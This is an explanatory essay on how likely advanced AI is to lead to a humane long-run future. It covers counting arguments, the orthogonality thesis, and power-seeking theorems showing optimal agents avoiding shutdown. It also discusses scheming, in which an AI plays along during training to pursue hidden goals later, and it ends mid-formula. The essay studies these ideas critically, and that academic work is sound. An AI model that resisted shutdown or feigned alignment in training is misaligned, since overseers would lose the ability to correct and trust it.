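# How likely advanced AI is to lead to a humane long-run future

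## The question, and what counts as a humane outcome

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data or experience to do things that would otherwise take human thought. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) describes its most advanced form as combining autonomy (it acts independently), generality (it can turn to almost any task) and intelligence (it is good at mental work), each at or above the level of the most capable people. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have asked for decades where civilisation would end up once such systems exist. In some possible futures people live well and freely and do not torment other creatures, while in others they live badly or there are no people. The odds of a humane future depend partly on forecasts and partly on what the word "humane" includes, so two people can agree on every forecast and still give different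 odds.

Civilisation's trajectory is the path it takes over centuries or longer. Many wars, elections and inventions don't change its later course. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) uses "trajectory change" only for lasting changes that make the world better or worse throughout the far future, as an end to all disease would. The far future here means everything from some surprisingly distant date onwards, say a hundred years after a decision. The paper separately lists lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a robust totalitarian regime, lasts for an extremely long time once the world has reached it. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions might count as neither if the survivors fully recovered. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) calls a recoverable collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but adds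 that morally we should perhaps treat both recoverable and unrecoverable disasters as unimaginably bad.

The probability of a long-run outcome is a credence, or degree of belief, because nobody can run the next thousand years repeatedly and count how often they turn out well. Bostrom argues that such credences can still be better or worse. If an argument rules out even one scenario, or shows that one spread of credences is less reasonable than another, the future is to that extent predictable. The more distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. It may be difficult to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five.

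Most of the credences at issue are also conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Write H for a humane future and A for the arrival of highly advanced AI. Then

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A),

where P(H | A) is the probability of a humane future given that the AI arrives. Take someone who thinks arrival 50% likely, and who gives a humane future 40% with the AI and 60% without it. Her overall credence in a humane future is 50%, but asked about the prospects under advanced AI she should answer 40%. Both answers are right, and they answer different questions.

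### Four things to fix first

The claim "a humane future has probability p" has a definite meaning only once the speaker has specified the set of futures under consideration, the threshold for "humane", the time horizon and what the probability is conditional on. Three estimates that Bostrom collected are hard to compare because they differ in the outcome or period they cover. John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher, put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom himself had written in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster, with no time limit, below 25%.

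The three figures look like neighbours. At an even rate, however, Leslie's 30% comes to about 7% per century, against at least 50% for Rees. Carry Rees's figure forward at the same rate and the chance of surviving five centuries drops to about 3%. Neither author need accept that arithmetic, since the danger may be concentrated in the near future, but without some such assumption the two numbers cannot be compared at all. Bostrom's figure concerns a wider event. An existential disaster, in his usage, includes any permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable development, so people could survive one. (He also warns that scholars who think the threats severe are likelier to write books about them, which would make the published estimates too gloomy as a group.)

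The horizon matters even more for a humane future because a humane outcome has to last. Suppose that a good society has one chance in a thousand of ending in any given year. Its chance of surviving a century is about 90%, a millennium about 37%, and ten thousand years less than one in ten thousand. It can have a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk falls over time. If the chance of ending were one in four in the first century, one in nine in the second, one in sixteen in the third and so on, the society would have an even chance of lasting for ever. Bostrom gives some reasons why risk might fall in this way: a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human mind) could bring much better foresight, settlements around several stars could not all perish in one disaster, and any technology that was going to destroy civilisation might have done so by then.

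When surveys ask AI researchers for the odds of good and bad outcomes, respondents largely set their own thresholds. One person may call a future good if it is free of mass poverty, while another may want it to come near the best that was possible. The surveys then average their percentages together, even though the thresholds differ.

### Two early maps of the possible futures

Bostrom sorted the possibilities into four families. The first is extinction, in which a species either dies out with no continuation or changes into something that no longer counts as the same species. The second is recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and rebuilds without end. The third is a plateau, in which technology levels off at or somewhat above the present level. The fourth is what he calls posthumanity, a condition with at least one of these features: more than a trillion persons, a life expectancy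 above 500 years, a large share of the population being far cleverer than anyone alive now, most people having near-complete control over what their senses take in, psychological suffering becoming rare, or some other change of similar depth.

He thinks the second and third families become less likely as the horizon lengthens. A civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering must stay within a narrow band of development, and in each cycle there is some chance that it will die out or break through to something new. Unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough, the pattern eventually ends with probability one. A plateau could last longer because it allows complete stasis, for instance under a very stable political system with much greater surveillance powers. Extinction and posthumanity become more likely as time passes, although a posthuman civilisation might slip back.

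A decade later, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, proposed a different division into four classes. In status quo trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is now. In catastrophe trajectories, one or more events significantly harm it, up to and including extinction. In technological transformation trajectories, a radical breakthrough sets it on a fundamentally different course. In astronomical trajectories, it expands beyond Earth. Baum and colleagues consider the status quo unlikely to persist, because the Earth will become uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, and the present pace of change makes some major transformation probable long before then.

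Neither scheme can be used as it stands to assign probabilities to futures. The classes would have to exclude each other and together cover every possibility, but they overlap, so percentages meant to total 100 would count some futures twice. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in their scheme, where a technological breakthrough could lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. In Bostrom's scheme, a species that turns into something else belongs under extinction and perhaps under posthumanity as well.

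Neither scheme sorts futures by how good they are. Bostrom's vertical axis shows technological development, and he notes that up is not necessarily better. Baum and colleagues leave theirs unlabeled because ethical theories differ over what belongs on it. Some theories value total quality of life, some the average, some the condition of the worst off, and others survival, whatever the size of the population. Baum and colleagues also mention disputes over whether a happy life inside an illusion is a good one and how much weight suffering should have against happiness. Both humane and horrible futures could fall under a plateau, a technological transformation or an astronomical expansion.

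Better knowledge of technology would not settle the question either. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if that is true, he notes, having a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all.

### Three tests and five cases

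People may judge whether a future is humane by any of three tests. The first is whether human beings survive and fare well. The second is whether human beings control what happens next. The third is whether humane values, such as kindness, freedom and concern for those who can suffer, continue in whatever beings then exist, human or not.

The tests give the same result for futures that everyone hopes for or dreads, but different results for some futures in between. The table shows the results for five cases. A digital mind is a computer-based system that has, or may have, experiences or interests that matter morally. The last two columns use two stricter definitions. A humane outcome is a lasting state in which people live well and freely and other beings that can suffer are treated decently. A human-centred outcome is a humane outcome in which humans still exist and decide their own future.

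| Case | Humans survive and fare well | Humans control the future | Humane values continue | Humane outcome | Human-centred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A kind AI keeps humans in comfort and gives them no say | Yes | No | In part | Only if private freedom is enough | No |
| 2. Humane successors live on after biological humans have gone | No | No | Yes | Only if the successors count as people | No |
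| 3. Free, rich humans live off the work of suffering digital minds | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4. A human dictator rules for ever through obedient AI | They survive; their welfare depends on the ruler | One of them does | No | No | No |
| 5. A free and prosperous world of humans | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other beings fare decently | Yes, on the same proviso | Yes, on the same proviso |

Each test, used alone, allows a future that many people would reject. The survival and welfare test allows the third case, in which the servants suffer. The human control test allows that case too, and on a loose reading it also allows the dictator, since he is a human in control. The test of whether humane values continue allows a world with no humans.

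The dictatorship also shows that an outcome can be inhumane even when an AI system is aligned, meaning that its aims match what the people it should serve want or value. The dictator's AI does exactly what he wants, and the problem is whose wishes it serves. To exclude him, "human control" has to mean control by people at large.

In the first case, it is unclear what "freely" requires. People in the care of a kind AI might choose their work, friends and beliefs without interference, yet have no vote on anything that matters to society as a whole. Someone who thinks private liberty is enough will call that humane, while someone who thinks a free life includes self-government will not. The definition of a human-centred outcome settles this question, but the definition of a humane outcome leaves it open.

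The fifth case is close to what William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two writers on the long-run future, call a "common-sense utopia". The case includes its proviso because a world of free and prosperous humans that kept factory farms going would fail the third test, however pleasant it was for its citizens. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012. A substantial fraction of farm animals suffer in factory farms, and Baum and colleagues write that they plausibly suffer so much that the total value of the world at present is below zero.

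### Keeping humans in charge

Aguirre makes the case for the second test. AI systems learn to reach goals without explicit instructions, which makes them hard to predict, and they work through vast arrays of numbers that nobody can read. He argues that people could not understand or predict a system that exceeded them in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once, and so could not control it. Power would pass to it whatever its makers intended. He leaves open whether it would treat people well, but writes that in either case "the future would belong to it, not us".

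He instead wants Tool AI, his term for capable AI that lacks the full combination of properties, and hard caps on the computing power used to train and run the largest systems. He does not rule out the first case forever. Humanity may one day choose to build systems more like "wise and powerful benefactors", but only once it has the science and institutions to do so safely, and as a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole. He objects to getting there by default, in a race between companies and nations.

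This position is more careful than a simple preference for human rule. Awkwardly, though, it implies that a handover everyone voted for would still end the human-centred outcome if nobody could take it back, because later generations would no longer be deciding anything. Aguirre himself calls the decision irreversible. Whether one generation's consent can bind all later ones is a question of political philosophy that progress in AI safety would not answer.

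The control test also has to be combined with the other two, because it doesn't rule out the third case. Aguirre does guard against the fourth. He lists concentration of power in a handful of companies or governments among the dangers, and he holds that many of those dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what people asked of it. He also doubts that the most powerful systems would stay obedient to anyone. If he is right about that, a permanent dictatorship through AI is less likely than it looks, because the dictator would lose control too.

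### Accepting successors

Others, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, would accept the second case or even welcome it. On this view, machines that descend from human culture can be heirs to civilisation, much as children are, and the end of the biological species need not be a tragedy.

The long horizon gives the view some support. Baum and colleagues point out that genetic drift alone is likely to turn human descendants into a different species, and that people may also engineer new biological or non-biological beings that could continue civilisation. They therefore count any civilisation that traces back to the present human population as "human civilization", including one led by robots. If a humane future must contain *Homo sapiens* in the strict sense, every future fails over a long enough horizon. We then have to decide which changes count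 as humanity continuing and which as it dying out. It is hard to see why slow drift over a million years should be acceptable but deliberate redesign over a century should not, unless speed or consent matters.

But Baum and colleagues chose their definition for convenience, to avoid constantly asking whether a civilisation was still in some sense human. It does not show that a robot civilisation would be a good one, and there are two reasons for doubt. First, the successors might feel nothing, in which case nobody's life in the second case would go well or badly. Second, it matters how the humans disappeared. Parents choosing digital children, a population dwindling in comfort and a massacre could all lead to the same successor society. The third test depends only on who is there afterwards and what they value, so all three histories score the same. Few people would judge them equally good,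 so a defender of succession has to add some condition about how it happens.

### Weighing every mind alike

A third group gives equal welfare equal weight, whoever has it. Baum and colleagues describe one version, time-neutral total utilitarianism, which counts all welfare equally, human or not, whenever it occurs. They offer it as an illustration, and some of the fourteen coauthors reject it. On this view, human survival and human control matter only for their effect on welfare. The second case could be far better than the fifth if the successors were numerous and happy. The third could be the worst of all if the servants greatly outnumbered the masters. A version that gave suffering more weight than happiness could count human population growth as bad.

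So whether the outcome is humane depends a good deal on how many digital minds there will be and how they will fare. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people on these questions in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a typical human's.

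The median estimate was 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will create one at some point. The median was 20% for creation by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. For 2040, the median was 50% among specialists in AI research and policy, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, though the forecasters' figure is unreliable because there were only seven of them.

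For the questions about numbers, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median expectation was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion within ten. The main reason was that training a system is expensive but running more copies is cheap, so whoever can make one digital mind can soon make many. One argument among the answers was that a human-like mind needs about 10^15 computing operations per second, so a trillion would need 10^27, and that this much effective computing power might well exist when the first digital mind does. A minority expected far slower growth. Leaving out those who answered "never", the mean time to reach a trillion was almost 500 years.

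If the median is roughly right, digital minds would have more than a hundred times the welfare capacity of all people alive today within ten years of the first digital mind. Under impartial weighing, human lives would then make up less than 1% of the moral total.

The respondents leaned slightly towards expecting those minds to fare well. Caviola and Saad asked them to rate the overall balance of welfare for all digital minds in existence ten years after the first, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median of the 52 answers was 5 and the mean was 4.4. One in five respondents expected a negative balance. This doesn't mean the respondents put the probability of a negative balance at 20%, since someone who expects a mildly positive balance may still give a negative one a 40% chance. Optimistic respondents pointed out that designers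 could build minds to enjoy their work, and that contented systems might sell better. More pessimistic respondents mentioned suffering during training, monotonous work, and users who fail to recognise that digital minds can be mistreated.

That last worry makes the third case more plausible than it sounds, because a society could be free, rich and well-meaning in its own eyes and still depend on suffering it had never noticed. The median respondent thought that humans would intentionally create only 37% of digital minds as digital minds. The rest would presumably arise in other ways, such as side effects of other work. Respondents also broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can be benefited or harmed. Caviola and Saad cite Bostrom and Carl Shulman among the writers who warn that people might keep treating digital minds as mere tools.

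There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through networks of people who already work on or near the subject, and they say the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The forecasts of numbers and welfare assume a condition that the median respondent thought only 40% likely. Some respondents also questioned whether anyone can compare human welfare with a machine's, or add up welfare across billions of minds. If they are right, the claim that humans would be less than 1% of the total has no clear meaning, although the suffering in the third case would be just as real.

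### The same credences under different tests

If highly advanced AI arrives, the possible outcomes by the year 3000 can be divided into the five cases and a remainder that holds everything else, such as extinction without successors or endless collapse. For illustration, we can assume that animals and digital minds fare decently in the fifth case, and give the first case a probability of 15%, the second 10%, the third 20%, the fourth 15%, the fifth 15% and the remainder 25%. These probabilities are invented, and serve only to keep the forecast fixed while the test for a humane outcome changes.

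| Test | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive and fare well | 50% (cases 1, 3, 5) | 65% (adds 4, if the ruler treats his subjects well) |
| Humans control the future | 35% (cases 3, 5) | 50% (adds 4, if one human ruler is enough) |
| Humane values continue | 25% (cases 2, 5) | 40% (adds 1, if kindness without self-government is enough) |
| Humane outcome | 15% (case 5) | 40% (adds 1 and 2) |
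| Human-centred outcome | 15% (case 5) | 15% |

Someone can thus report anything from 15% to 65% without changing their beliefs. Whatever weights they use, the probability of a human-centred outcome cannot exceed that of a humane one, because every human-centred outcome is also humane.

Which news counts as good also depends on the test. Suppose researchers find a reliable way to detect suffering in digital minds and governments act on it, shifting ten percentage points of probability from the third case to the fifth. The probability of a human-centred outcome rises from 15% to 25%, but the probability that humans survive and prosper does not change, and neither does the probability that they are in control.

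## Counting possible futures

The percentages for the five cases were invented. To replace them with real ones, somebody has to get from a range of possibilities to probabilities, and the quickest way is to count. A counting argument is an inference from "most possibilities are of kind X" to "X is likely". For the long-run future it runs as follows:

1. Most of the goals that a powerful AI could have, and most of the futures that could follow its arrival, are not humane.
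2. Nothing favours the humane ones over the rest.
3. So a humane future is unlikely.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, sets out a typical counting argument about survival. According to this argument, a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless training selects strongly for those goals, the AI will probably have others, and everyone will die. A humane future requires more than survival, so even fewer goals must be compatible with it.

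### Intelligence and goals

Much of the support for the first premise comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states it, essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can take on almost any mental task.) A highly intelligent machine could have no goal except making paperclips or calculating more decimals of pi, and it would not come to find that goal silly just by becoming more intelligent. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds the example of an AI whose goal is to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines a map of all possible minds on which all humans fit inside one tiny circle.

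All of this concerns what is possible. Bostrom hedges the thesis with the words "more or less", which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) interprets as marking a claim about what we should typically expect to be possible. But the range of possibilities doesn't show how often each one occurs. Hardly any of the millions of distinguishable paint shades are white, black, grey or silver, yet most new cars are one of those four colours because buyers and manufacturers choose them.

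If the thesis is true, intelligence alone will not lead an AI to adopt humane goals, however intelligent it is. Its designers, training data and customers still might. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire. He sets this point aside to see what follows without it.

### Dividing up the possibilities

Getting from possibility to probability requires a further principle, usually the principle of indifference, which gives all outcomes the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. But the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes, even if we learn nothing new about the future. If we divide the future into humane and not humane, a humane future has a probability of 1/2. If we divide it into extinction, rule by AI, human tyranny and a humane outcome, the probability drops to 1/4.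 Splitting the humane outcome into three, according to whether people stay on Earth, leave it or do both, raises the probability to 3/6, or 1/2.

The finest division of possibilities isn't necessarily the right one for assigning equal probabilities. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) illustrates this with dice. A die lands on each face a sixth of the time because people make dice to behave that way. If we instead treated every angle at which the die could come to rest as equally likely, we would expect it to balance on a corner regularly.

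Bertrand's paradox, which the May 2026 post works through, is a purer case. The problem is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4. Each method treats a different set of possibilities evenly, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn.

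The word "random" does not specify a measure, a rule that assigns weights to possibilities. With infinitely many possibilities, even "most" is undefined without one. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so counting desires cannot show which act more of them favour.

One repair, from the philosopher Michael Huemer, is to apply indifference only to whatever explains the rest. If X causes Y, we may spread our probabilities evenly over the possibilities for X, but must then work out the probabilities for Y from those. This would rule out an even spread over possible futures, since futures have causes, but we would still have to choose which cause to start from. An AI's behaviour may depend on its goals, its goals on the numbers inside its network, and those numbers on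 its training data. An even spread at one of these levels is usually uneven at the next.

### Seventy-three futures on a list

The forum list *60+ Possible Futures* illustrates the problem. It has 73 entries, 22 in which nobody builds AGI and 51 in which somebody does. Going by the list's headings, humans die in 8 of those 51. Weighting the 51 equally would give humanity an 84% chance of surviving AGI.

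That is no reason for comfort, because the share of deadly futures depends on how finely the list divides them. Two of the eight deadly entries describe an AI turning everyone into paperclips, and differ only in whether the AI is conscious. Merging them lowers the deadly share from 16% to 14%. Splitting each of them by ten possible paperclip colours instead raises it to 26 in 69, or 38%. Dividing a possibility into finer ones doesn't change its total probability, and the probability we give a newly noticed future has to come from the other futures or from whatever we had kept back for "something else".

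The compiler treats the list as a brainstorm, asks readers how likely each entry is, and adds their suggestions if they seem at least 0.01% likely. If all 73 entries only just met that standard, together they would account for less than 1% of the probability. The entries also overlap. For example, the list has separate entries for an AI that obeys the law and for a physical limit on intelligence, but both could happen. One reader commented that the real future would probably be a hybrid.

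The first premise assumes a link between goals and futures that also fails in the entry where an AI finds it can pursue its own goals in a distant galaxy and leaves humanity alone. Inhumane goals need not produce an inhumane future, just as the dictator's obedient AI did not produce a humane one. So even if we knew the proportion of humane goals, we would not know the proportion of humane futures.

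### Shuffling the rewards

Some researchers have tried to replace the list with a proper measure. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a limited number of states. Its chances of reaching each next state depend only on its current state and what it does there, and a reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time.

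Turner and colleagues take any one reward function and assign its rewards to the states in every possible order, counting each order, or permutation, once. An action "tends to be optimal" if, whichever reward function they start from, it does better than the alternative under at least as many permutations as it does worse. They do not claim that all reward functions are equally likely.

In their main example, an agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't come back. It could stay forever in any of four states: the shutdown state, one in the left room and two in the right. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and the rewards are permuted among these four states, shutdown has the highest reward in at most a quarter of the permutations. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal in at least three-quarters of them. Turner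 and colleagues had proved a bound of at least half, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised it to three-quarters. The effect is stronger when the agent has more places to go. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The general theorems concern power, which Turner and colleagues define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s,

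POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ (between 0 and 1) measures how much later rewards count, and E averages over the reward functions under consideration. If every state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much power on most permutations. Under some further conditions, moving towards the first state also tends to be optimal.

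These proofs show that we can expect a machine to prefer staying switched on without projecting human instincts onto it. Their assumptions are strict. The agent must act optimally in a finite world whose state it can observe, and its options must have the right symmetry. Most important here, every permutation counts equally. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. They later write that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

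The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller defines the states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large connected region that the agent can never leave, where each state is some harmless activity such as counting sheep. The theorems now imply that most permutations favour going to Dreamland. If the agent could rest in 97 states there and three elsewhere, about 97% of permutations would favour it. One could reply that any sensible agent would regard counting sheep in 97 ways as much the same as being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but it relies on a judgement about what the agent is likely to care about rather than on a count of states.

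Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by permuting its values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would give us a robber, but that doesn't mean the helper narrowly avoided being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things she might have done wouldn't make her more likely to do them either. Her values came from her upbringing and character, and he thinks that the values of a capable AI with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data would likewise depend on more than luck.

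Seeking power, in the theorems' sense, need not lead to catastrophe, since even an agent that wants to save the whales has reason to do it. The theorems would support a gloomy forecast only if agents sought enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture roughly this but do not prove it.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow assigns probabilities directly to desires. He represents an agent's desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent better. He then draws the numbers at random, with no world favoured over any other, and asks what a perfectly rational agent with those desires would do.

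In a one-off choice between two acts, an agent is equally likely to favour either, because every set of desires that favours the first has an equally probable mirror image that favours the second. This holds even if one act preserves the agent's life or brings it resources. Such things may be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first.

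He does find some biases. The agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble over many worlds has the average of their values, which is seldom the highest value among several options, whereas a sure thing has the value of a single world, which may be very high. The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that give it more choices later. But a bias here means only that the agent is more likely to choose such an act than it would be if every option were equally likely. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

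In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also considers an agent with randomly generated goals and gets a somewhat stronger result. He assumes only that swapping the values of any two outcomes never changes the probabilities, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. If one path leaves open everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to take the wider path. If the wider path extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. If one path merely contains a relabelled copy of the other's possibilities, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, it follows only that the agent is at least as likely to take that path as the other.

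Tarsney and Gallow treat survival differently. For Tarsney, a dead agent can only do nothing, which a living agent can also do, so survival includes every option that death offers. In Gallow's one-off choices, living and dying are two acts with different consequences, and random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When living brings more choices later, the bias towards more choices that Gallow describes applies, and the two accounts differ less. Tarsney admits that his method can rarely rank real options, because most actions close off some possibilities while keeping others open. He thinks his result predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is also the case that worries people most.

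When readers objected to how Gallow spreads probabilities over desires, he asked which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks power-seeking is likely, but it applies equally to anyone who finds his results reassuring, because all these measures treat outcomes evenly. Under them, a world of flourishing people and a world of paperclips are equally likely to be what the agent wants most. Tarsney defends this symmetry as a way of expressing ignorance about an agent's goals. If we were that ignorant, we could use his theorems to work out what to expect, but we know something about how people make AI systems.

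### Why neural networks can add

Belrose and Pope also criticize counting, but their target is an argument about scheming, in which an AI plays along with its makers during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on scheming, had argued that schemers can have almost any long-term goal, whereas an AI that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific ones. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so on this argument we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

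Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is plainly false. Their example is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways to assign a sum to every pair and still get all 992 examples right. That number has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these assignments give nonsense on pairs outside the examples. Networks trained this way do get new sums right, though they would almost never learn to add if training picked an assignment at random.

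Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that scored almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks often lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training must be much more likely to find the good ones.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of his argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so without some account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves real weight. Belrose and Pope answer that there also seem to be lots of ways for a network to memorise its examples and learn nothing general. This comparison badly weakens any inference from numbers alone, but it doesn't establish their own conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Once an argument for scheming is refuted, the probability still depends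 on the other evidence. Their estimate therefore has to rest on the evidence they offer about the kinds of function that networks learn most easily.

Several readers, including Evan Hubinger, defended a corrected count. They argue that the addition example counts the wrong things, because training adjusts the network's internal numbers, and many different settings of those numbers can produce the same behaviour. Simple rules, such as the rule for addition, correspond to far more settings than arbitrary tables of answers do. If we weight each rule by its share of the settings, we should expect networks to generalise. They also apply this reasoning to goals and maintain that, on any reasonable weighting, most of the weight still falls on goals that differ from human values.

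A sceptical reader asked what the counting still contributed to the argument. You can safely infer that your lottery ticket will lose, because every ticket has the same small chance of winning. But if a coin has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, you cannot infer that a guess near 60% for its bias is probably wrong just because almost all possible guesses are wrong. One defender replied that we can still count if we weight each possibility by its probability. That is correct, but the argument then depends on the total probability of the inhumane goals, not on how many there are. Its second premise, that nothing favours the humane goals, becomes a claim about training that needs its own evidence. Simplicity does not settle the matter for either side, because the simplest goal that fits the training may not be one that anybody wanted.

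### How strong the selection must be

In the discussion under the May 2026 post, a commenter defended the argument by applying it to the choice of measure. The commenter argued that we may not know the right measure, but almost any we could choose would give friendly goals a tiny share unless we built in very specific information. The post's writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments and answered with an example from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that would grow into an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or something similar. Yet the intelligent animals we actually meet usually have legs, because evolution selected for them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the AI argument with one used by creationists, who count the possible sequences of a protein, find that very few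 would work, and conclude that no natural process could have found them.

Both comparisons show that a strong selection process can produce outcomes that make up only a tiny share of the possibilities, but not that such a process exists for humane goals. Evolution favoured legs because they helped animals survive and breed, and the addition network learned to add because its examples were correct sums. According to the post, we don't know how hard it is to create a process that reliably produces AI systems that don't kill us.

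A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let f be the share of possible futures that are humane on some measure, and suppose that the processes at work make each humane future k times as likely as each of the others. Then

P(humane) = kf / (kf + 1 − f).

If f is one in a million and there is no selection, k is 1 and the probability is also one in a million. The probability is still only about 0.1% when k is 1,000, but it reaches 50% when k is a million and 99% when k is a hundred million. If events select against humane futures, for instance because kind actors lose out in competition, k is below 1 and the probability is lower than f.

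The selection that taught networks to add was vastly stronger than a k of a hundred million, extravagant as that value sounds. The commenter who wanted to keep the counting argument made a similar allowance for training, putting the chance that a superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10^9,999 if it were chosen at random and at perhaps 50% after training. The commenter said these were the first numbers that came to mind, but almost all of the gap between them is an estimate of k.

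Counting possible futures can therefore show that a humane one won't come about by default, in the sense of a random draw from everything possible. Something has to select for it, whether that is training, deliberate human choice or some other pressure, and anyone who expects a humane future should be able to say what. How strongly any of these selects for it is an empirical question that counting can't answer.

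## Evidence from how AI systems are trained

Training is the most likely candidate for the process that selects an AI system's goals. Counting arguments leave this process out and treat the goals as if they were drawn at random. How strongly training favours humane goals depends on what each stage does to the model and on how the model behaves in conditions that training didn't cover.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

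Most leading AI systems are built on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. These models acquire their behaviour in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. After enough pretraining, the network can continue almost any kind of text.

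To predict text well, a network has to learn a lot about people. When somebody in a story breaks a promise, anger or an apology usually follows, so predicting such stories well requires learning what people expect of each other. The network also learns how swindlers and torturers talk. A network that has only been pretrained may continue a text kindly or cruelly, depending on how the text begins.

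In the second stage, post-training, developers select the behaviour they want. They usually start with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from a second network, trained on many human comparisons to predict which of two answers people tend to prefer. For tasks such as programming, an automatic check can supply the score.

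In a common version, the training program also penalises the model for moving far from where it started. The ideal result is then

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

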